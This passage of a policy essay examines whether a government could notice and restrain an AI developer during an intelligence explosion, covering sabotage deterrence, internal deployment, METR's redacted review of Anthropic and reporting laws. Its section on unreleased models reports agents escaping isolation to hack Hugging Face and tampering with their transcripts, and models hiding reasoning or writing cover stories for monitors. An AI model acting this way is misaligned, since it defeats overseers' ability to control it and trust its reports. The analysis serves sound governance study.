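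Herd's point about the state's monopoly on force is another obstacle for the company. Together, these obstacles mean that a government would probably win if it confronted a company early, while its own forces were still loyal, but they don't make the government likely to start the confrontation.

### Unable, unwilling or too late to matter

A government can lose its power to stop an AI developer in three ways. It may become unable to win by force. It may still be able to win but not want to, because it depends on the developer or trusts the developer's AI. Or it may be too late to undo the harm, even if the government wins.

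An AI developer with no weapons, and no control over the state's weapons, could not defeat the government by force, but it could still make the government unwilling to stop it. It would need only a very good product, because the government would hand over its work voluntarily, one useful contract at a time.

80,000 Hours describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that the US government loses the power to stop. In 2029, out of fear of China, the government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The President proposes to block Apex's merger with its main competitor, but the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger fails, and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the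 executives could seize control of the council outright but don't need to.

The race ending of *AI 2027* has the same order of events. In December 2027, officials are already coming to depend on the AI, but it doesn't turn against people until 2030, so the government may have become unwilling to intervene two years before it became unable to.

Trusting a company's AI creates a different problem for a government than depending on the company. Officials who only depend on the company may know the danger and be looking for another supplier, but those who trust its AI see nothing to fix and may well ask the AI itself whether there is a problem.

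For now, a government can easily quarrel with an AI company because other companies sell something nearly as good. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to coerce Anthropic. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith, treats that dispute as a basic conflict between the corporation and the nation-state, which must keep its monopoly on force. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* warns that one company's small advantage could multiply into an insurmountable lead. The government would then have no comparable supplier to switch to.

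Lock-in can come even earlier, because a single irreversible act may be enough. Once a company's model weights are on servers around the world, even an army at full strength can't get them back. A hidden loyalty that has spread to every later model is almost as hard to undo, since the government would have to find it and then replace the systems it works with. Some good outcomes can also become unreachable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion, and that people will have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession during it. It compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. People in that world would settle many permanent questions badly, even if nobody defeated them.

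These events can happen in any order. A company that kept its best AI to itself and secretly developed weapons could become too strong for the government to defeat, even if the government had never depended on it. That seems less likely than gradual dependence because it requires both secrecy and hardware. To be in time, a government has to act before whichever event comes first. Dependence is the hardest to pin to a date, because it grows with each contract and no single contract looks decisive.

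### When the developer is in another country

From the start, a government can't send police to a foreign developer, take it to court or order its electricity shut off. A state that fears a rival's lead has to rely on trade pressure, sabotage or war. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold essential chipmaking components until the leader shares its model. Nuclear weapons also matter against a foreign developer, whereas no president would use one on a data center in the United States.

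For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two sizes of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most ways, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that ability too. AI might find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defense that works. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. If he is right, a lead in AI might never be fully decisive between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues respond that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to use its weapons in a crisis.

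*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will act well before that point, sabotaging a rival's AI project if the rival comes close to a strategic monopoly or seems about to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to discourage anyone from seeking a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would escalate in steps. Spies would read the developer's messages, and then insiders or hackers would quietly spoil its training runs, much as Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. If that weren't enough, the attackers would openly hit cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

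Critics doubt that states would take the threat seriously enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that the scheme works only if each state expects superintelligence, knows that its rivals expect it too, and believes they will act. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear program. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, though they think it more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that security agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That is a good reason to expect states to prepare, but it doesn't show that a president would approve the attack.

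It is also unclear what sabotage would achieve. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues also argued in an early critique that a state which gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the rival, force it to spend money on defenses and reveal its intentions. This is a weaker claim than that sabotage would deter the rival. Mowshowitz asks what a few months of delay would achieve. It would give a government that would otherwise be one month late enough time to act.

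The argument also depends on the speed of takeoff. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which is consistent with the estimates in the previous section. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. If it couldn't, a rival would have little reason to risk a war to stop it.

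All of this assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory assumes. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful, since states can improve their ability both to observe a rival's projects and to sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect any such arrangement to be temporary because, as hardware and algorithms improve, projects will need fewer chips and be easier to hide.

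## Why might a government not see the change happening?

A government can look inside its own companies far more easily than inside a rival country's, but it may still not see much. By late 2026 any official could learn that AI was speeding up AI research, because the companies had published this. It was much harder to find out how fast the research was going and how good the best unreleased models were, and those two things largely determine how long a government has left to act.

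### The best models start work before anyone outside sees them

AI companies use new models internally before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. In January 2025, a post in the AI evaluator METR's *Updates* argued that testing models before public release is an inadequate way to manage their risks, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't try to give it many general skills because it was built for internal work. An official who followed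 only the general index would have missed a large improvement in the ability that matters most for takeoff.

By November, the gap between internal and public models seems to have been wide. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen sources described internal debates, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

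The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement, but unreleased models had already shown advanced abilities. One of them, a research version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Chan and colleagues describe another case, in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to take hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they stole private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done.

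Staff at both companies have discussed whether to use future frontier models only internally. That would make misuse by outsiders harder, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also end the product launches from which everyone else learns how far AI has come.

Even the same model can do more inside an AI company than outside it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their systems with 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. A ministry that used the model through an ordinary subscription would learn little about what thousands of copies can do together.

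The companies don't see everything either, so a government that received all of a company's information would still miss what the company missed. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. In 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

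### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best available test of what an outsider can learn. METR called its access unprecedented. From August 12 to October 29, its staff could study Anthropic's training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and the company's own estimates of how much AI was speeding it up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

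Some of the most useful information Anthropic gave METR was simply the date each model became available to most employees. With these dates, METR could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Anyone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible.

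Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are almost exactly what anyone estimating a warning window would want, because they bear on the returns to research effort and on how much a shortage of chips slows progress.

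Anthropic's reason for withholding the information was that it could help other developers go faster. That would give everyone less warning, so it is a good reason not to publish the information, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few officials under secrecy rules. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report contained nothing strictly false, but its wording understated how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. Anthropic said there that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration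 of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A twofold speedup matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Early in November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had, based on what it expected from future models. Readers of the private report would have known in August that the company might already have met the threshold, about three months before readers of the public report would probably have found out.

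In an earlier report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could agree only because it knew of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public material. An official without METR's knowledge would have had to either trust the company or reject a conclusion that was probably right.

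Evaluators' access has improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, so that evaluators would understand its systems about as well as it does. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR test internal models, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, but each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared.

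All of this depends on the companies' goodwill. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with a legal right to the data could criticize companies without risking its access.

### What companies have to report

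Of the main reporting rules, California's come closest to addressing the problem because they explicitly cover developers' internal use of their own models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the state adopted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from this use. They must send the summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

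But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause harms such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A company whose models had tripled the speed of its research could truthfully report a low risk of such an incident without mentioning the speedup. The summary also goes to a state emergency office rather than to the people in Washington who could act on it.

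New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows fifteen days. Faster reporting helps when something has gone wrong, but the incident-reporting requirement does not cover a research program that is going extremely well.

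The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but they don't have to do so until they put the model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so it is unclear how far the rules apply to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

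Specialists already know about these gaps. Chan and colleagues cite a January 2026 paper by Kwon and Casper on internal deployment gaps in AI regulation, and a June paper by Pistillo on how the AI Act treats internal deployment. The main change since then is that Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord in September, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

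In the earlier example of a government that arrived four months late, the first sign was a company's routine filing about the speed of its research. None of these rules clearly requires that filing. Without it, the government would start responding later, after a leak or an accident, and its inspectors would have even less chance of arriving in time.

### Economic statistics may look normal until late

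Officials who lack data from AI companies may look for an intelligence explosion in the statistics they already collect. Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued that economic output is a poor guide to takeoff. He thought the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters most. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and follow them after different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them to happen together. Businesses throughout the economy have to adopt AI and reorganize around it before output rises noticeably, while an AI or its owner only has to neutralize the opposition to take power.

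Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Watching world output would not have warned people whose countries were conquered before then. He doesn't put much weight on the analogy, and he accepts that growth could speed up years before the point of no return.

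When the two discussed it, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because AI products might take far less time to develop than earlier technologies, so businesses could put each generation to use before a much better one arrived. That seems plausible for software that workers can start using the same day, but less so where a business has to redesign its operations or wait for permission. His argument also depends on companies selling their best models.

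US figures for the third quarter of 2026 fit Kokotajlo's argument so far. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, which is fast for a rich country, but at that rate it would take about sixteen years to double, far longer than the four years in Christiano's scenario. Part of the growth also came from spending on the AI build-out itself. Output per hour worked, a better measure of AI's effect on the rest of the economy, was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. In roughly the same period, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

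This shows that the pace of AI research can double at a leading company without an obvious effect on national productivity. It doesn't prove Kokotajlo right, because growth could still accelerate before anything irreversible happens. The figures also arrive late. The revised growth estimate came out on November 25, eight weeks after the quarter ended. If research were going ten times faster than normal, about a year and a half of progress at the normal pace would happen in those eight weeks.

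AI companies' revenue is a more direct signal. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. The growth rate rose in large part because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. The combined rate could therefore rise even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was growing faster than before. Revenue also gives no information about models that a company doesn't sell.

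### Everyone can find a reassuring weakness

AI is very good at some things and bad at others, so people can form opposite impressions of the same system. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to METR. If an official asks a skeptical adviser for an example of AI failing, the adviser will be able to give a real one.

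Most examples of tasks AI does badly are irrelevant here, because an intelligence explosion needs AI to be good at AI research, not at everything. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate that research before most other work. It is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and no one has better data on it than the companies. A minister who judges AI by how little it has changed hospitals or schools may be looking at work that will change much later. Weaknesses in designing experiments or deciding which results to trust would be a better reason to relax, but few people outside the companies can tell whether the latest internal model still has these weaknesses.

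The figures that companies publish can also be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this meant for research, and noted that colleagues disagreed with his modeling. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before. Then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that something else changed, but engineers might only be writing code for ideas they would once have discarded. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

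Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic what question staff had answered in its published survey and how long they had spent answering it. The staff estimate of about twelve times, from October, came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. An official could therefore choose between estimates of twelve times, eight times, four times and METR's two times. These estimates measure different things at different dates, and an official would need some expertise to know that METR's is closest to the pace of AI progress.

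### Could a company really keep it secret?

There are good reasons to think a government would find out anyway. More than two dozen people were willing to talk to Axios for its story. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI and then said publicly what they expected. Nobody can hide the construction of the largest data centers. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months, so outsiders can soon examine something comparable to a company's latest product. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published internal measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, and companies that sell shares to the public have to warn investors about important risks.

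For these reasons, a large American company probably couldn't carry out an intelligence explosion without the government suspecting something. Officials now seem more likely to hear many alarming claims, without being able to tell which are true or how urgent they are, than to be kept unaware of one company's dramatic lead for a year or more.

A delay of a few months could still make a government act too late. The four-month lag starts when a closed model is released, so the full delay also includes any time the company used the model internally before then. At twice the old pace of research, four months would bring eight months' worth of progress, and at ten times the old pace, more than three years' worth. Satellite pictures of a data center can help analysts estimate how many chips it holds, but they don't show whether those chips are serving customers or running AI researchers. Employees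 can tell reporters that a model frightens them, but officials lack the data to check such leaks. Chan and colleagues find that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven, and a company can stop publishing its numbers once they become embarrassing or too useful to a rival.

Leaks may also become less informative as AI takes over the research. Thousands of people at the leading companies now work on these systems, and many would notice a sudden change. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. If AI does nearly all of a company's research, few employees may understand what its models are doing, even if many are willing to talk to a reporter.

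## Why might a government see the signs and still not act?

A warning about AI leads to restraint only if officials believe it, understand its implications, want to slow their own country's companies, and have the staff and legal powers to do so. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were all calling for slower development. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen".

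### Disbelief and the missing fire alarm

Superintelligence sounds like science fiction, and an official who doubts it can easily find an expert who agrees. In March 2025, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the *New York Times* columnist for being too certain that AGI was close, though he agreed it would matter a lot when it came. An adviser on AI policy reported in June 2025 that Congress, with important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. That account appears in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page also describes policymakers who assume the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who assume regulation will fix the problem.

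Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event short of AGI itself would end this kind of disagreement. He cited a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People don't want to look panicky, so they glance at the others, who are also trying to look calm. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

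In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to provide no clear signal that it was time to act. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned partly that chess was easier than they had thought, and they could explain away later milestones in the same way. Even leading experts can be wrong shortly before a breakthrough. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

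Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, replied that even fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stay put even when an alarm rings. She thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. One of her examples is the ozone layer. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted national bans on the chemicals responsible. It came out in 1976, nine years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. A reader of the essay on LessWrong, where it is titled *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that groups rarely coordinate well before a disaster, and pointed to Covid, Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. The ozone bans show that groups sometimes do, but they are only one example.

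So far, Yudkowsky has been right about milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* cites a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical candidate for an alarm. AI reached that standard in July 2025, and fourteen months later Washington was still deeply divided.

Grace was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about embarrassment. Yudkowsky had imagined that even a flood of frightening results might only get sober people to say AGI was perhaps fifteen years away. By 2025 a recent White House adviser was publicly saying it would probably arrive within about four years. Grace also suggested that a public warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was, because someone respected takes responsibility for the judgment. Roughly this happened in September 2026, when Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for senator in Michigan,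 said a new warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so government could catch up.

Fear of looking foolish explains less of the delay than it once did, because an official who wants to raise the alarm can now quote the people who build the technology.

### Believing it, but as a problem about hacking or China

Ben Buchanan, the adviser who led AI policy in the Biden White House, told Klein (2025) in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* that the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, radar, GPS and the internet. Officials therefore understood those technologies and could shape them, but they had no such advantage with AI.

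When Klein asked what would happen if China reached AGI first, Buchanan began with what he called a narrow case, in which AI helps a country break into networks and analyze the information it steals. This is a serious danger that security officials already know how to think about. Labor officials can likewise treat AI as a question about jobs, and trade officials can treat it as a question about chips.

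Officials can easily miss AI that speeds up AI research because it falls outside their existing jobs. An official who thinks of AI as a hacking problem will ask whether outsiders can get around a model's safeguards, but may never ask how much research the model is doing inside the company that built it. Faster AI research also leaves officials less time to deal with every other danger.

Klein pressed Buchanan on why an administration that expected something so important had asked so little of the companies, with almost everything voluntary. Buchanan answered that policy needs "intellectual humility", and that there is no contradiction in expecting transformative AI soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He defended chip export controls as a good measure in almost any future, and the AI Safety Institute as a foundation for the next administration.

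In a LessWrong discussion of *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one reader argued that the government clearly did not know, because anyone who understood the companies' plans would see the need for immediate and decisive action, such as a ban or nationalization. This reader was very skeptical that AGI was so close, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified drastic measures. Another replied that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything so complicated, although some teams inside it surely do.

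The first reader is too quick to conclude that the administration failed to act because it didn't understand the danger. A government can understand a danger well and still not know which measure would reduce it, and a hasty nationalization could have made things worse. But the administration did find one forceful measure it was confident about, which was meant to slow China and left American companies free to go as fast as they could.

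### Why a better understanding can lead to a faster race

A government can wake up to AI without restraining it. It wakes up when people with authority come to believe that AI could soon determine who holds power. It restrains AI when it delays dangerous systems or allows them only under conditions that make them safer. The response delay lasts until the government restrains AI, and waking up can make that delay longer.

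A simple comparison shows why. Suppose officials think a pause would lower the chance of losing control of AI by *c* percentage points, but raise the chance that a rival gets decisive AI first by *r* points. Let *C* and *R* stand for how bad they think those two outcomes would be, and *K* for the economic cost of pausing, in the same units. They will favor a pause when

*c × C > r × R + K*

If officials see AI as an ordinary industry, *C* and *R* are both small, so the economic cost, *K*, decides the matter and they leave the companies alone. If they then learn that AI is a hundred times more important than they thought, *C* and *R* both grow a hundredfold and *K* hardly matters. But if *c* is 2, *r* is 5 and the two outcomes seem equally bad, the officials still reject a pause, and they have a much stronger reason to help their own companies win.

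They would change their minds only if they learned something more specific. Evidence that nobody can reliably control the newest models might raise *c* from 2 to 10, and a credible agreement with China could bring *r* close to zero. The effect of a warning therefore depends on what it is about. Discovering Chinese spies in an American lab would make racing look more urgent, whereas a demonstration that a model deceives its developers would be a reason to stop. The frightening demonstrations that Aschenbrenner expects to make Washington take AI seriously could be of either kind.

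American policy has mostly favored racing. Klein called reaching AGI before China the "controlling priority" and said almost everyone agreed on it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes the US government for being the "chief enabler" of American AI companies under both Biden and Trump, through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. In September 2026 Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Someone who believes that already accepts much of what the AI companies say about how important their product is, and has concluded that the companies should hurry.

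### What restraint would cost the officials

Restraining AI would also hurt officials politically. AI investment is contributing to economic growth, and voters would notice a slowdown well before they noticed any benefit. Officials wouldn't win elections by preventing a disaster that most people never expected. But elections don't always favor the companies. Rogers was running in a swing state at a time of growing public unease about AI, so calling for a slowdown may have helped him.

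Democrats mostly agreed in September that the matter was urgent, but they disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, while other Democrats wanted a select committee or federal safety reviews. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026 and would probably remain so until early 2029, when the next president takes office. In the fast case above, decisive capability could arrive as early as July 2028.

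Officials also depend on the companies for advice, and the companies have interests of their own. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline began with a claim by Amazon's researchers that they could get around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the claim to the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that a government without its own way to evaluate such claims lets private companies determine public decisions.

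The AI companies' warnings are easy to dismiss. Some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley see them as a ploy by the leading companies to get favorable rules. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed.

An AI company that stops development alone may hand its lead to a less careful one, so even a sincere company would ask for a rule that binds everyone. Officials can reasonably be suspicious of that request, because a cynical company would make it too. Since they can't tell from the request whether a company is sincere, they need evidence that doesn't depend on its motives, such as independent tests.

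Others have given up on restraint. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that regulation would need a shared morality the country no longer has, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. If enough officials agree with him, they won't build regulatory institutions that might have worked.

### Too few people, slow budgets and uncertain powers

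A government that wants to restrain AI needs people who understand it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) warned that the US government was falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that this could leave it unable to handle the dangers AI creates. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives more recent figures.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
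|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a job listing involves AI | Four times higher in the private sector than in the public sector | Vaintrob |
| Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts | 70–90% | Vaintrob |
| Uses of AI that federal agencies reported for 2025 | More than 3,600 at 41 agencies, up 69% in a year | Brookings |
| Reported uses still in a pilot or earlier stage | Nearly 60% of those with known status | Brookings |
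| Federal technical job listings since 2016 that mention AI | Just under 3% overall, about 8% in 2024 | Brookings |
| Full-time federal listings requiring AI expertise, January 2025 to April 2026 | 160 | Brookings |

Adoption is growing quickly, but these figures are only indirect evidence of the government's ability to restrain AI, since a tool that speeds up benefit claims does little to help anyone inspect a frontier lab. The hiring figures are more relevant and worse. The government also cut its workforce in 2025, and many of its new AI specialists were easier to dismiss because they were still on probation.

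Vaintrob traces government's slow adoption of AI to scarce talent, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules, and a culture in which staff risk a lot by trying something new and gain little if it works. None of these problems will disappear because AI becomes more urgent. Being a year behind the private sector also matters more as research speeds up.

The budget process alone could be too slow. Agencies begin planning a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. In the middle case above, AI reaches decisive capability seventeen months after AI research is fully automated, so an agency that asked for money through the normal process on the day of full automation would get it a month too late.

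Vaintrob also worries that agencies might neglect AI for years and then rush to adopt it after a crisis, when they would have less time to test it and the companies selling it would have more bargaining power. *The AI Adoption Gap* lists the danger that officials become dependent on AI, but a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more on it. The danger does deserve more attention, since Apex AI, the fictional company described earlier, gains its power by supplying a government that is eager to use its products. Buying more AI doesn't give an agency the ability to test and replace the systems it uses, and it needs to be able to do both.

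Unsettled law is another source of delay. The June order relied on a 2018 export control law, but nobody has settled whether that law covers a foreigner who uses a model running on American servers, since the software never leaves the country. A company that wanted to resist the order would have had a serious argument in court. One of Anthropic's customers sued eleven days after the order.

Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026), called the situation "the worst of all worlds", in which officials make arbitrary decisions and Congress doesn't function. The agencies are divided too. The Defense Department holds most of the government's AI contracts, so the department with the strongest military reasons to want better AI soon probably also has much of the government's practical experience with it.

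### When is waiting reasonable?

There is a respectable case for doing little, because early rules can be wrong and hard to remove. One reader who discussed the Klein interview gave the example of the standards the US government set for mobile homes in 1976. The reader said odd details in the rules made the homes look low-class and disqualified many from ordinary mortgages, which held back a cheap and fast-growing kind of housing for decades. Johnson made a similar point about AI when he said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rules that Congress doesn't yet understand.

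Warnings about AI have also been wrong before. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The government's own pilot projects suggest that AI may take many years to spread through the economy, which would give officials time to learn from smaller problems.

These arguments support modest measures better than inaction. Most fire alarms are false, but people still leave the building because leaving takes little effort. A reporting rule or a team of government testers is a similarly small burden, and officials can drop either if the danger fades. The argument from slow adoption is the weakest of the three, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt its products.

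A government that has passed no law may be prudent or may be failing. If it is prudent, it should be spending money to learn more, by hiring specialists, getting access to AI companies' internal models and finding out which of its legal powers would hold up in court. It is failing if it cuts its experts while complaining that the evidence is unclear.

A government that is open to evidence decides in advance what would change its mind. Grace notes that fire alarms exist because somebody built them, and that people can write a cautious policy long before an emergency without looking frightened. Anthropic did something similar when it set a threshold for AI-accelerated research. A government could also adopt a threshold and name the official who must act when a company crosses it. Buchanan's humility would be more convincing with such a commitment, even if the 14-point plan came later. If officials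 instead find a new reason to wait each time AI passes a milestone, more evidence is unlikely to persuade them to act.

A prudent government applies the same standard of evidence to speeding up AI development as to slowing it down. Officials who are confident enough in superintelligence to spend heavily on reaching it first can't also say that it is too speculative to regulate.

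## How quickly have governments moved in past emergencies and in exercises?

The US government took about two and a half months to go from its first official warning about Covid-19 to measures that could slow the epidemic, and 28 months to go from Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb to a full-scale program. Almost fifty years passed between the first widely reported deaths among workers making leaded gasoline and the first binding national rule on the fuel. This range is so wide that it includes a precedent for almost any forecast about AI. Exercises that put officials in an imagined AI crisis are more relevant, but most of them begin after somebody has raised the alarm.

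### Three response delays

In this table, a serious action commits the government to more than studying the problem, and an effective action is large enough to change the outcome.

| Case | First credible warning | First serious action | First effective action | Months from warning to serious action | Months from warning to effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
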